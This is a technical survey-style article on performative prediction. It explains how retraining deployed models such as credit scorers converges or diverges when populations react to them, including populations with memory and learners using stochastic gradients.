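# Performative prediction over time: populations with memory, reinforcement learning and several learners

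## How a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes what they predict. Ordinary supervised learning fits a model to past examples and assumes that future examples will come from the same source. This assumption holds for weather forecasts, which don't affect the rain, but fails for credit scores and traffic forecasts, because people act on the prediction, or on the decisions that follow from it, and the next batch of data reflects what they did. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act instead of describing one.

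A bank that predicts which loan applicants will default trains a model on past repayment records, deploys it (puts it into use), collects new records and trains again. In between, the bank charges applicants with a high predicted risk a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default, so the prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Applicants also learn what the bank rewards and change their behaviour to match. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard this second effect as harder to fix. The bank can address the first effect by giving the model the interest rate as an input, but once borrowers rearrange their finances, the correlations in the old records no longer hold.

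Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, show in a field experiment that people change their phone use when a model rewards it. The 1,557 participants in Kenya used a smartphone app that imitates digital credit products, which turn records of phone use into credit scores. In many weeks the app offered a participant money for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text message sent after 6 pm, and the size of the change showed how hard that behaviour is to fake. The estimates in the later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), imply that the same reward per action shifts outgoing texts about fourteen times as far as outgoing calls. The researchers also paid people for being classified in a particular way, such as as high earners. When they disclosed the formula, standard models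 lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while models built to allow for manipulation lost about 8%.

Some responses to a score are genuine improvements. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) told a randomly chosen group from more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers that they could view their FICO score, a standard American credit score. Late payments fell and scores rose. A lender's next dataset would correctly record these people as better risks. Neither experiment follows a model through many rounds of deployment and retraining, however, so evidence about the cumulative effect comes mostly from theory and simulation.

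Economists encountered this problem first. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast alters the activity it forecasts and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous (a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome), its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the forecast equals the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys this history and treats the later theory of retraining as its algorithmic counterpart. The 1954 argument proves that a self-consistent forecast exists but gives no procedure for reaching one. Retraining is such a procedure, though it may not reach a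 self-consistent forecast.

### Stable and optimal models

The machine-learning version dates from 2020, in the first draft of a paper with the same main title as the survey. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, built it around one device, the distribution map. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Then D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when the model with parameters θ is deployed: in the bank's case, which features applicants show and how often they repay. A loss function scores predictions against outcomes, and the performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

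PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

So θ enters twice, once as the thing under test and once as a cause of the test data. Retraining, which the papers call repeated risk minimization, works on the first role only. It takes the data that the current model produced, finds the best fit, deploys it and repeats:

θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable, or just stable, if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. To check stability, one can collect data under the current model, refit, and see whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to certify, since it depends on D(θ) for models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected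 under a stable model give no reason to change it, even if a different model would do better on the data it would produce.

A biased coin shows how the stable and optimal models differ. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature x is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, so the prediction changes the probability it is trying to predict. Under squared loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1−ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1−2ε). With the illustrative values μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable θ is about 0.222, and its predictions match the true probabilities. The optimal θ is 0.25, and its predictions are slightly too far from 1/2, because the coin's true coefficient under that model is only 0.225. The optimal model still has the lower loss, because predictions further from 1/2 make the coin more biased and therefore easier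 to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to a low loss "steering", as opposed to "learning". Given a current model φ, they split the performative risk of a candidate θ into its loss on today's data D(φ) and the change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). Learning reduces the first part, and steering reduces the second by moving the population to where prediction is easier. Retraining can also move a population, but only as a side effect, because its objective doesn't depend on how the data will move.

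### When retraining converges

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the population reacts to the model and how much the fitted model changes in response. Perdomo and colleagues measure the first with the sensitivity ε, the most the data distribution can move per unit change in θ. They measure this movement with the Wasserstein-1 distance (or earth mover's distance), which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and is the least total work, mass times distance carried, needed to reshape one pile into the other. The distance is 3 if every applicant's savings rise by 3 units, and 1.5 if only half of the applicants' savings do.

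Two properties of the loss limit how far the fitted model moves when the data shift. Smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss at a given θ can change when a data point moves by one unit. Strong convexity, c (γ in several papers), means that the loss as a function of θ has an upward curvature of at least c everywhere. The larger c is, the less a given change in slope can move the θ that minimizes the loss.

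The theorem combines these in one number, ρ = εβ/c. If ρ is below 1, Perdomo and colleagues proved, exactly one stable model exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting point at a linear rate:

distance to the stable model after k rounds ≤ ρᵏ × initial distance

"Linear" here means every round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds shrink the error about a thousandfold. With ρ = 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

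The proof compares the populations that result from deploying two models a distance d apart. These populations differ by at most εd. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any θ differs between them by at most βεd. The slope is zero at the best fit for the first population (leaving aside fits at the edge of the allowed range), so the second population's slope there is at most βεd. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least c per unit of distance from the minimum, so the second population's best fit lies within βεd/c, or ρd, of the first one's. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. When ρ < 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to a single fixed point.

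Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is dropped. Without strong convexity, take the loss βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y equal εθ. The average loss is then a sloped straight line, so the best fit is always at one end of the range, and deploying it reverses the slope. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. This is surprising because in ordinary learning a lack of curvature only slows the search for a good model. Without smoothness, the loss can have a kink that lets a modest shift in the data move the best fit a long way. In the paper's example, which uses a variant of the hinge loss, retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). If the loss has both properties but ρ is 1 or more, the population's reaction can undo everything a round of fitting gained.

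The condition is a worst-case guarantee, so a system that violates it may still converge. One simulation used 18,357 real credit records and assumed a formula for how three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, respond to the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. A variant that takes a single gradient step per deployment also converged for small ε, although none of the values tested met that variant's theoretical cutoff.

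When retraining converges, the resulting model is often reasonably good as well as stable. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if the loss is strongly convex, every stable model lies within 2Lε/c of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit move in a data point. Stable and optimal models are therefore close when the deployed model influences the data only weakly.

### The one-dimensional model

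All of this becomes visible in a model that predicts a single number. Suppose that the deployed prediction is θ, that outcomes then average a + bθ, and that their spread around the average does not depend on θ. The gain b says how far the mean outcome moves per unit change in the prediction. A positive gain describes self-fulfilling predictions, like the bank's interest rates. A negative gain describes self-negating ones, like a forecast of an empty road that fills the road with drivers. Under squared loss, (y − θ)², the best fit to any data is their mean, so retraining becomes

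θ(t+1) = a + bθ(t)

When b ≠ 1, the only fixed point is θ* = a/(1−b). Subtracting it from both sides of the update gives θ(t+1) − θ* = b(θ(t) − θ*), so every round multiplies the error by b. The theorem gives exactly the same rate. The slope of the squared loss changes by 2 per unit of y and by 2 per unit of θ, so β = c = 2 and they cancel. Raising θ by one unit shifts the whole distribution by |b|, so ε = |b| and therefore ρ = |b|. Perdomo and colleagues used this model with a = 1 to show that their bound cannot be improved.

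The following sequences are a constructed illustration, with a = 1 and a first prediction of 0.

| Gain b | Fixed point | Successive predictions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles from one side |
| −0.5 | 0.667 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | settles while alternating |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | growing oscillation |
| 1.2 | −5 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368 | runaway |

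The path alternates when b is negative and settles when |b| < 1. All four rows have a stable model, θ*, which is also optimal because the performative risk here is (a − (1−b)θ)² plus a constant, which is lowest at θ*. In the last two rows, retraining stays at θ* if it starts exactly there and moves away from it after any other start. "Stable" in this literature therefore means unchanged by retraining, which is weaker than the everyday sense of returning after a disturbance. The unlimited growth results from assuming a linear response. Default rates cannot exceed 100%, so a real population's response would eventually reach a limit or stop being linear.

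In the runaway case, with b = 1.2, every retrained model fits the latest data perfectly, but after each deployment the mean outcome exceeds the prediction, first by 1, then by 1.2, then by 1.44. An analyst could easily mistake this for a population drifting upward for reasons unrelated to the model. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain more often, but here that makes the predictions diverge faster.

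Similar swings occur with several features. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary regression had a squared loss of 0.27 on unmanipulated behaviour and 3,961 once people responded to it. Retraining on only the latest period produced rules that alternated between a high and a low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to fake. The swings shrank with retraining on all past periods, but the rules came near equilibrium only after more than a thousand had been announced.

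### A response with a jump

A stable model still exists when the gain is large, but one may not exist when the response is discontinuous. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats the threshold example from the 2020 work, in which the prediction θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is squared, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the deployed θ is 0, every outcome is 1, so retraining on the latest data moves θ to 1. Every outcome is then 0, so the next retraining moves θ back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

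Retraining from any other starting point also fails to settle, because no prediction reproduces itself. Any prediction up to 1/2 produces outcomes whose best fit is 1, and any prediction above 1/2 produces outcomes whose best fit is 0. The graph of the response therefore jumps across the diagonal without touching it, which the continuity condition of 1954 rules out. The sensitivity is also infinite, because predictions of 0.5 and 0.501 lead to outcomes a full unit apart, and that gap stays the same however close the second prediction is to 0.5. An optimal model exists at θ = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, but retraining alternates between the two worst models, each with a loss of 1.

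Institutions create jumps like the one in this example whenever they act on a cutoff. Schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff treat nearly identical pupils on either side of it differently. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work on Wisconsin public schools that reports a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff. To handle such jumps, they let the learner draw its model at random from a mixture.

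The distribution map also omits much of what a real lender faces. The map has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, whereas borrowers take time to adjust and keep habits from earlier scoring rules. The lender works from a finite sample, and a recession raises defaults whatever model is in use. Nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the learner chooses sequences of actions, its policy may change how one situation leads to the next, which a single shift in the data does not capture. Other lenders also retrain on the same borrowers. A lender that has worked out its own gain can choose a model for the population that the model will create, instead of repeatedly retraining on the latest data.

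## Populations that remember earlier models

A distribution map has no memory and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it also doesn't specify how long people take to react. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may need years to learn what a new model rewards. A bank that retrains every quarter would then collect data from applicants still adjusting to last year's model.

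Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to such populations. They replaced D(θ) with a transition map Tr(d; θ), which gives the next data distribution from the current distribution d and the deployed model θ. In each round the institution deploys a model, the population responds, and the institution bears the model's loss on the new distribution:

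d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t))

As before, retraining chooses the model that best fits d(t). The past matters only through the current distribution, so d has to contain everything the population remembers. If Tr ignores d, the framework reduces to the memoryless one.

### What a transition map can describe

In one of Brown and colleagues' three examples, the population consists of k equally large groups that learn about new models at different speeds. Group 1 reacts to the model now in use, group 2 to the one before it, and group k to the one from k−1 rounds ago. All groups follow the same memoryless rule D(θ). To express this as a transition map, d records each group's distribution separately, and in every round each later group takes the distribution that the group ahead of it had in the previous round.

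Another example is geometric decay, in which the population moves a fixed share δ of the way in each round:

Tr(d; θ) = (1−δ)d + δD(θ)

In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) interpret δ as the share of people who become aware of the current model each round. Their example is city parking, where drivers may not notice a new price at first, or may find it inconvenient to park elsewhere. If the same model stays in place, a fraction 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ of the response has happened after n rounds. With δ = 0.5, that is 50% after one round, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

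The same pattern can arise when every individual adjusts partially. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) describe spammers who want to get past a filter but face a penalty both for straying from the message they originally wanted to send and for changing the message they are sending now. Such a spammer does best by moving a fraction δ of the way towards the message that would be best in the long run. The larger the penalty for changing the current message, the smaller δ is.

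In the remaining example, people move between a set of conditions with probabilities that depend on the model (a Markov chain), so Tr(d; θ) = A(θ)d, where A(θ) is the matrix of transition probabilities. Suppose that under a lenient lending rule, 10% of borrowers in good standing fall behind each year and 30% of those who are behind recover. The share behind then settles at 25%. Under a strict rule, both probabilities are 15% and the share settles at 50%. If the bank switches from the lenient rule to the strict one, the share behind rises from 25% to 32.5% after one year and 37.75% after two. The gap between the current share and the level where it settles shrinks by 30% each year under the strict rule and by 40% under the lenient one. The speed of adjustment therefore depends on the model, whereas under geometric decay it is always δ.

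Later work has applied the framework to other mechanisms. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), for instance, the data within each group stay the same, but the groups grow or shrink depending on how accurate the model is for them.

### Stable pairs and the convergence theorem

If the bank leaves one model in place, the population may eventually stop changing. A distribution d is a fixed point for a model θ if Tr(d; θ) = d. The pair (d, θ) is stable if d is a fixed point for θ and θ is the best fit to d. Both requirements are needed because a model can be the best fit to this quarter's data while the population is still changing.

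Some populations never stop moving. Suppose that next round's mean outcome is always 1 minus this round's, whatever the model. A population that starts at 0 then alternates between 0 and 1 under a single unchanging model. To exclude this, Brown and colleagues limit how strongly the next distribution can depend on both inputs:

distance between Tr(d; θ) and Tr(d′; θ′) ≤ ε × (distance between d and d′) + ε × (distance between θ and θ′)

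The distance between distributions is again Wasserstein-1. If ε is below 1, the distance between any two populations under the same model is multiplied by at most ε each round, so every starting population converges to the same fixed point for that model. The assumption therefore rules out lasting effects of history. For example, a town where lending has largely stopped cannot stay poor under a rule that would have kept a prosperous town prosperous. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also notes that its contraction assumption excludes populations with several fixed points.

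For retraining to converge, ε has to be smaller still. Brown and colleagues proved that if the loss has smoothness β and strong convexity c, and

ε(1 + β/c) < 1,

then exactly one stable pair exists, and retraining converges to it at a linear rate from any starting point.

The proof follows the memoryless one but tracks the population and the model together. For two situations, (d, θ) and (d′, θ′), let A be the distance between the distributions plus the distance between the models. After the population reacts, the two new distributions are at most εA apart. The best fit moves by at most β/c per unit of movement in the data, so the two retrained models are at most (β/c)εA apart. The new total distance is at most ε(1 + β/c)A. One round of reaction and retraining is therefore a contraction, and by Banach's theorem it again has a single fixed point.

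Without memory, the condition was εβ/c < 1. For squared loss, where β = c, memory lowers the cutoff for ε from 1 to 1/2. This is the largest possible proportional drop, because β in this theorem is also an upper bound on the curvature of the loss and so cannot be smaller than c. If β is nine times c, the cutoff falls only from about 0.111 to 0.1.

These results assume that the institution sees the entire distribution. If it retrains on a finite sample instead, Brown and colleagues require 2ε(1 + β/c) < 1 and guarantee only that the model gets within a chosen distance of the stable pair. The number of samples needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features. Learning from a single example per round requires a different analysis.

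### Memory that accumulates

A counterexample in the same paper shows that the lower cutoff is necessary. The loss is squared, every person has the same outcome d, and the population follows

d′ = 1 + εd + εθ

Retraining sets θ equal to the latest outcome, so each round turns d into 1 + 2εd. The table compares this with a population without memory, whose outcome is 1 + εθ. The values are constructed for illustration, and every case starts with a prediction and an outcome of 1.

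| Population | ε | Successive predictions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 0.4 | 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.952 | settles at 5 |
| With memory | 0.6 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368 | steps grow by a factor of 1.2 |
| Without memory | 0.6 | 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.176 | settles at 2.5 |

Memory makes the difference at ε = 0.6 because the effect of a change in the model accumulates, becoming much larger than it was in the first round. If the prediction rises by one unit and stays there, the outcome rises by 0.6 in the first round. In the second round, the higher prediction adds another 0.6 and the population retains 60% of the earlier rise, for a total of 0.96. The total reaches 1.176 in the third round and eventually approaches 1.5.

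The long-run gain in this example is ε/(1−ε). It follows from a formula derived by Izzo and colleagues, in which a model's long-run effect is its direct effect divided by 1 minus the fraction of the previous state that carries over (with several dimensions, the division becomes a matrix inverse). The long-run gain is 0.667 at ε = 0.4 and 1.5 at ε = 0.6. Even without memory, retraining diverges when the gain exceeds 1, so the cutoff is at ε = 0.5, where the long-run gain reaches 1.

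The theorem's condition is likewise the memoryless condition applied to how far the population will have moved once it has finished reacting. Brown and colleagues show that the fixed-point distributions of two models differ by at most ε/(1−ε) times the distance between the models. Replacing ε with ε/(1−ε) in the memoryless condition gives εβ/(c(1−ε)) < 1, which rearranges to ε(1 + β/c) < 1. A lender who measures the response one round after deployment would find a gain of 0.6 here and wrongly conclude that retraining is safe.

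### Memory that averages

Under geometric decay, if the bank holds θ fixed, the population approaches D(θ), the distribution that a population without memory would reach at once. Memory of this kind spreads the same total response over more rounds, without any hidden amplification.

In the one-dimensional model, where D(θ) has mean a + bθ, retraining sets the prediction to the current mean. The update becomes

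θ(t+1) = (1−δ)θ(t) + δ(a + bθ(t))

The fixed point is still a/(1−b), but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − δ(1−b) instead of b. The following constructed cases use δ = 0.5 and a = 1, and the first prediction and initial mean outcome are both 0.

| Gain b | Factor without memory | Factor with δ = 0.5 | Successive predictions with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 |
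| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0, 0.5, 1.05, 1.655 |

When b = −1.5, a population without memory overshoots further every round. With δ = 0.5, half of the old mean remains in the data and offsets most of the overshoot, so retraining converges quickly. When b = 0.5, there is no overshoot, so the old data only slow convergence. When b is above 1, the factor stays above 1 for every positive δ, so slow adaptation delays divergence but doesn't prevent it. The divergence could also be harder for an institution to notice, because the predictions drift less in each round.

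When the gain is negative, the damping depends on δ. At b = −1.5, retraining converges for any δ below 0.8, and at δ = 0.4 it reaches the fixed point in one round. At δ = 0.9, the population reacts so quickly that the factor is −1.25, and the swings grow again.

The theorem above is stricter than necessary when memory decays geometrically. With δ = 0.5, half of any difference between two populations carries over, so ε is at least 0.5 and the condition fails however weakly people react to the model. This happens because ε bounds both the carry-over and the reaction to the model. If we instead bound the carry-over by 1−δ and the reaction by the sensitivity of D, the same proof steps show that each round multiplies the distance from the stable pair by at most 1 − δ(1−ρ), where ρ is the contraction factor without memory. That bound is below 1 whenever ρ is, so the original condition is enough.

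For the mean outcome, the counterexample d′ = 1 + εd + εθ is a case of geometric decay. At ε = 0.6 it behaves like a population with δ = 0.4 and b = 1.5, and the geometric-decay formula gives the same factor, 1 − 0.4(1 − 1.5) = 1.2. Whether adding memory to a model makes retraining less stable therefore depends on what stays fixed. The long-run gain rises if people react as strongly as before in the first round and then keep reacting, but it does not change if the total response stays the same and takes longer.

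The example with k groups also averages, since each dataset mixes reactions to the last k models. Its transition map fails the theorem's assumption for every ε below 1, because a disturbance that enters through group 1 passes undiminished from group to group until it drops out after k rounds. Brown and colleagues therefore needed a separate argument. The error of the next model is at most ρ times the average error of the last k models, which is at most ρ times the largest of them. Over every k rounds the largest error thus shrinks by at least the factor ρ, and retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1. (The rate printed in the theorem, k(1−ρ)ᵗ, must be a slip, since it would make convergence fastest where the population reacts most strongly.)

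In the one-dimensional model with k late groups, retraining settles for any gain b between −k and 1, so three groups are enough for it to settle at b = −1.5. The benefit comes from mixing reactions to different models, not from the delay itself. If the whole population reacted to the previous model instead of the current one, the update would be θ(t+1) = a + bθ(t−1), and the swings would still grow at b = −1.5.

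### Retraining every round or waiting

An institution that knows its population adapts slowly might prefer to wait before it retrains, so that the new model fits settled data. Brown and colleagues analyse this strategy as Delayed RRM (repeated risk minimization, or retraining). The institution deploys a model, measures how far the data move in the first round, and uses ε to calculate how many more rounds the population needs to come within a chosen tolerance of its fixed point. It retrains only after those rounds.

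The guarantee for Delayed RRM is weaker in two ways. It requires the long-run sensitivity ε/(1−ε) to be below c/(2β), half of what plain retraining allows, and it needs more rounds. To get within a distance τ of the stable model, plain retraining takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/τ). Delayed RRM needs about that many retrainings, with up to about that many deployments for each, so its total grows with the square of log(1/τ). Reducing τ from 1/100 to 1/10,000 doubles the bound for plain retraining and quadruples it for Delayed RRM.

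For the accumulating population from before, with ε = 0.4, plain retraining removes 20% of the error per round and cuts it a hundredfold in 21 rounds. If the institution instead holds each model for five rounds, each retraining removes about 33% of the error. It then needs 12 retrainings to reach the same accuracy, but these take 60 rounds.

Waiting between retrainings can also prevent convergence. Under geometric decay, holding a model for n rounds has the same effect on the retraining factor as raising δ to 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ. With b = −1.5 and δ = 0.5, retraining every round gives the factor −0.25 from the table. Retraining every second round gives −0.875, which barely converges, and retraining every third round gives −1.19, which diverges. In this population, the unsettled data kept the retrained model from overshooting, and waiting for the data to settle removes that effect.

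For k late groups, the natural schedule is k-Delayed RRM, which retrains every k rounds, when all groups have caught up with the latest model. This is equivalent to memoryless retraining at 1/k of the speed, and each retraining multiplies the error by at most ρ. Plain retraining has the same theoretical guarantee per k rounds but uses k times as many retrainings. In the one-dimensional model with k = 3 and b = 0.5, plain retraining is somewhat faster in elapsed time. Its error is eventually multiplied by about 0.72 per round, compared with 0.79 for the delayed schedule.

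The strategies also differ in what the institution must know beforehand. Delayed RRM needs a value for ε, and k-Delayed RRM needs the number of groups. Plain retraining needs neither, but guaranteeing that it converges requires some knowledge of how the population reacts.

Izzo and colleagues also object on practical grounds to waiting for the population to settle, because the institution must meanwhile keep using models it already expects to replace, and users bear the losses. This objection is weaker where decisions rarely change anyway. For example, Ray and colleagues note that many cities announce parking prices once a quarter. The researchers' algorithms hold each price for a whole period before adjusting it, although they search for the optimal price rather than a stable one. Designers of reinforcement learning systems face a similar choice about when to retrain if the environment shifts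 gradually under a new policy.

### A simulation with fast and slow borrowers

Brown and colleagues tested plain retraining and k-Delayed RRM on the credit data that Perdomo and colleagues had used for the memoryless case. They gave each of k = 3 groups a copy of the same 18,357 records, so the groups started out identical. A classifier predicted who would run into financial distress within two years. People then shifted the features they could manipulate by an amount proportional to ε, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk. Each group reacted to a model of a different age. The simulation ran for 300 rounds with ε set to 1, 25 and 75.

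k-Delayed RRM converged with fewer retrainings than plain retraining at ε = 1 and ε = 25, but plain retraining converged in fewer rounds at every setting tested. This matches the theory's trade-off between computation and elapsed time. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, both methods reached high accuracy long before the models stopped changing, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either. At ε = 75, the accuracy of k-Delayed RRM rose much more slowly.

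The groups differed only in how soon they learned about a new model, and this alone gave them unequal results. Under plain retraining at ε = 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more negative predictions (predictions that the person is unlikely to default) than the slowest group over the first 10 rounds. Under k-Delayed RRM, the difference was 2.09%. In later rounds, the models settled and the groups converged to the same rate. Brown and colleagues had expected the delayed schedule to be fairer, since it lets slow groups catch up before the model changes again, but they found no clear advantage for either method.

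The gap is temporary because the model settles. If the bank kept changing its rule for other reasons, such as new regulation, the slowest group would always be reacting to an outdated rule, and the disadvantage could persist. The simulation assumes the reaction formula and the delays, so it can compare the two retraining schedules but cannot show whether real borrowers learn this way.

### Stable and optimal models in the long run

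When a population remembers earlier models, a model's loss depends on which models came before it, so the model has no single performative risk. Brown and colleagues therefore judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its average loss on the fixed-point distribution that the population reaches if the institution deploys that model forever. The optimal model is the one with the lowest long-run loss. This definition requires ε below 1, which ensures that the fixed point exists and does not depend on the starting population.

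With L again the most the loss can change per unit move in a data point, every stable model lies within

2Lε / (c(1−ε))

of every optimal one. This is the memoryless bound, 2Lε/c, with the long-run sensitivity ε/(1−ε) in place of ε.

Let D be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss on that data higher by at least (c/2)D². The optimal model has the lower long-run loss overall, so its loss must fall by at least this much when the population moves from the stable model's fixed-point distribution to its own. These two distributions are at most εD/(1−ε) apart, so its loss can fall by at most LεD/(1−ε). Therefore (c/2)D² ≤ LεD/(1−ε), which gives the bound D ≤ 2Lε/(c(1−ε)).

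In the biased coin example from the memoryless theory, adding memory widens the gap between the stable and optimal θ. Without memory, and with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable θ is about 0.222 and the optimal θ is 0.25. In a constructed variation, the coin also carries over a tenth of its previous bias, so its next coefficient is 0.2 plus a tenth of its present coefficient plus a tenth of θ. The stable θ becomes μ/(1−2ε) = 0.25, and the optimal θ becomes μ/(1−3ε), or about 0.286. The gap grows from 0.028 to 0.036 because memory also amplifies what the model gains by making the coin more predictable.

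Long-run loss excludes the institution's losses while the population is still adapting, so a model with an excellent fixed point may perform badly for years if people adapt slowly. Izzo and colleagues mention total loss over the whole period as an alternative objective. They also observe that the problem is equivalent to a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The state is the current population, and each action is the choice of a model to deploy.

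All of these guarantees depend on a transition map that stays the same over time. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that such a map exists or to measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional, meaning that retraining is a sensible method if the world does not react too strongly to its own history or to the institution's choices. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responds to a range of deployed models.

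A transition map can describe memory and delayed reactions, but an event such as a recession would change the map itself. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the distribution map vary with time and compares the learner with a sequence of stable or optimal models that also changes over time. Farina and Perdomo instead drop the limit on sensitivity, and their result on stable mixtures also holds when the data depend on the entire history of deployed models.

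## Learning from samples while the population moves

Retraining, as described so far, fits each new model to a whole distribution. A real lender sees applicants a few at a time. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train on a stream of examples, doesn't need the distribution. It takes one example, computes the slope of the loss there, and moves the parameters a short way downhill:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η × (slope of the loss on example k)

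The step size η sets how far the parameters move. In ordinary learning, every example comes from the same source, so the errors in individual slopes average out. Here each example comes from a population that the current model has shaped, and deploying the updated model changes that population again.

### Greedy and lazy deployment

In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved the first convergence guarantees for this method. They separate updating a model from deploying it, because only deployment moves the population. In their running example, an app forecasts how long a trip will take. Under greedy deployment, the app revises and publishes its forecast after every trip. Under lazy deployment, it leaves one forecast in place for several days, takes a gradient step for each trip, and publishes only the final result.

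If ρ = εβ/c is below 1, greedy deployment converges to the stable model. With steps that shrink roughly as 1/k, where k counts the examples, the expected squared distance to the stable model also shrinks as 1/k, the usual rate for data that don't react to the model. Feedback makes the constant in the bound larger, because c − εβ = c(1−ρ) replaces the curvature c. The bound scales with the inverse square of this quantity, so at ρ = 0.9 reaching the same accuracy may take up to about a hundred times as many examples as without feedback.

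Under lazy deployment, the learner uses about kʳ examples in the kth deployment, for a chosen r. The data distribution doesn't change while a model is deployed, so the learner's steps approach the best fit to that distribution, and the procedure approximates retraining. The squared distance then falls roughly as 1/kʳ. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 examples and 10,000 deployments to reduce the squared distance to 1/10,000. Lazy deployment needs about 100 deployments and a million examples with r = 2, or about 10 deployments and 100,000 examples with r = 4. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, improved on this with methods whose number of deployments grows only logarithmically and which need few additional examples.

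Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared the two schedules in a simulation of the one-dimensional model with positive gains. Greedy deployment did better when the gain was small, and lazy deployment did better when it was large. Near the cutoff, c − εβ is almost zero, so each greedy step makes little progress, whereas the steps between lazy deployments are as effective as on fixed data. Lazy deployment also did clearly better in the credit simulation at ε = 100, although the guarantee there requires ε below about 0.01. The credit result is weaker evidence for lazy deployment than it looks, because lazy deployment approximates full retraining, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had already found the stable model on this problem by running full retraining until it converged.

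### A bias that shrinks near the stable model

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao explain why methods built for fixed data still work when the model changes the population. If the learner could sample from the distribution that the stable model would produce, it would face an ordinary problem with a fixed solution. It cannot do this without already knowing the stable model, but the current population differs from that distribution by at most ε times the current model's distance from the stable model. The average slope is therefore wrong by at most εβ times that distance.

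Far from the stable model this bias may be large, but the correct slope is large too, because strong convexity makes it at least c times the distance to that model. The bias is never more than a fraction ρ of the correct slope (leaving aside constraints and penalties on θ). If ρ is below 1, the learner's average direction is therefore less than 90 degrees from the correct one. The angle is at most 30 degrees at ρ = 0.5 and at most about 82 degrees at ρ = 0.99. The bias vanishes as the learner approaches the stable model, whereas a bias of constant size would pull the learner to the wrong model.

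Most of this argument also applies to methods other than plain gradient descent. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao extended it to several standard ones, including clipped gradients, dual averaging and, when the feedback is weaker, accelerated gradients. But the argument does not account for the direction of the bias, which determines whether smaller steps help in the one-dimensional model.

### What small steps can and cannot fix

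With half the squared loss, greedy deployment in the one-dimensional model becomes

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + η(y − θ(k))

where y is the latest outcome. At η = 1 the learner replaces its prediction with that outcome. Since outcomes average a + bθ, each step multiplies the average error by 1 − η(1−b). The factor under geometric decay was 1 − δ(1−b), so a small step by the learner has the same average effect as a slow reaction by the population.

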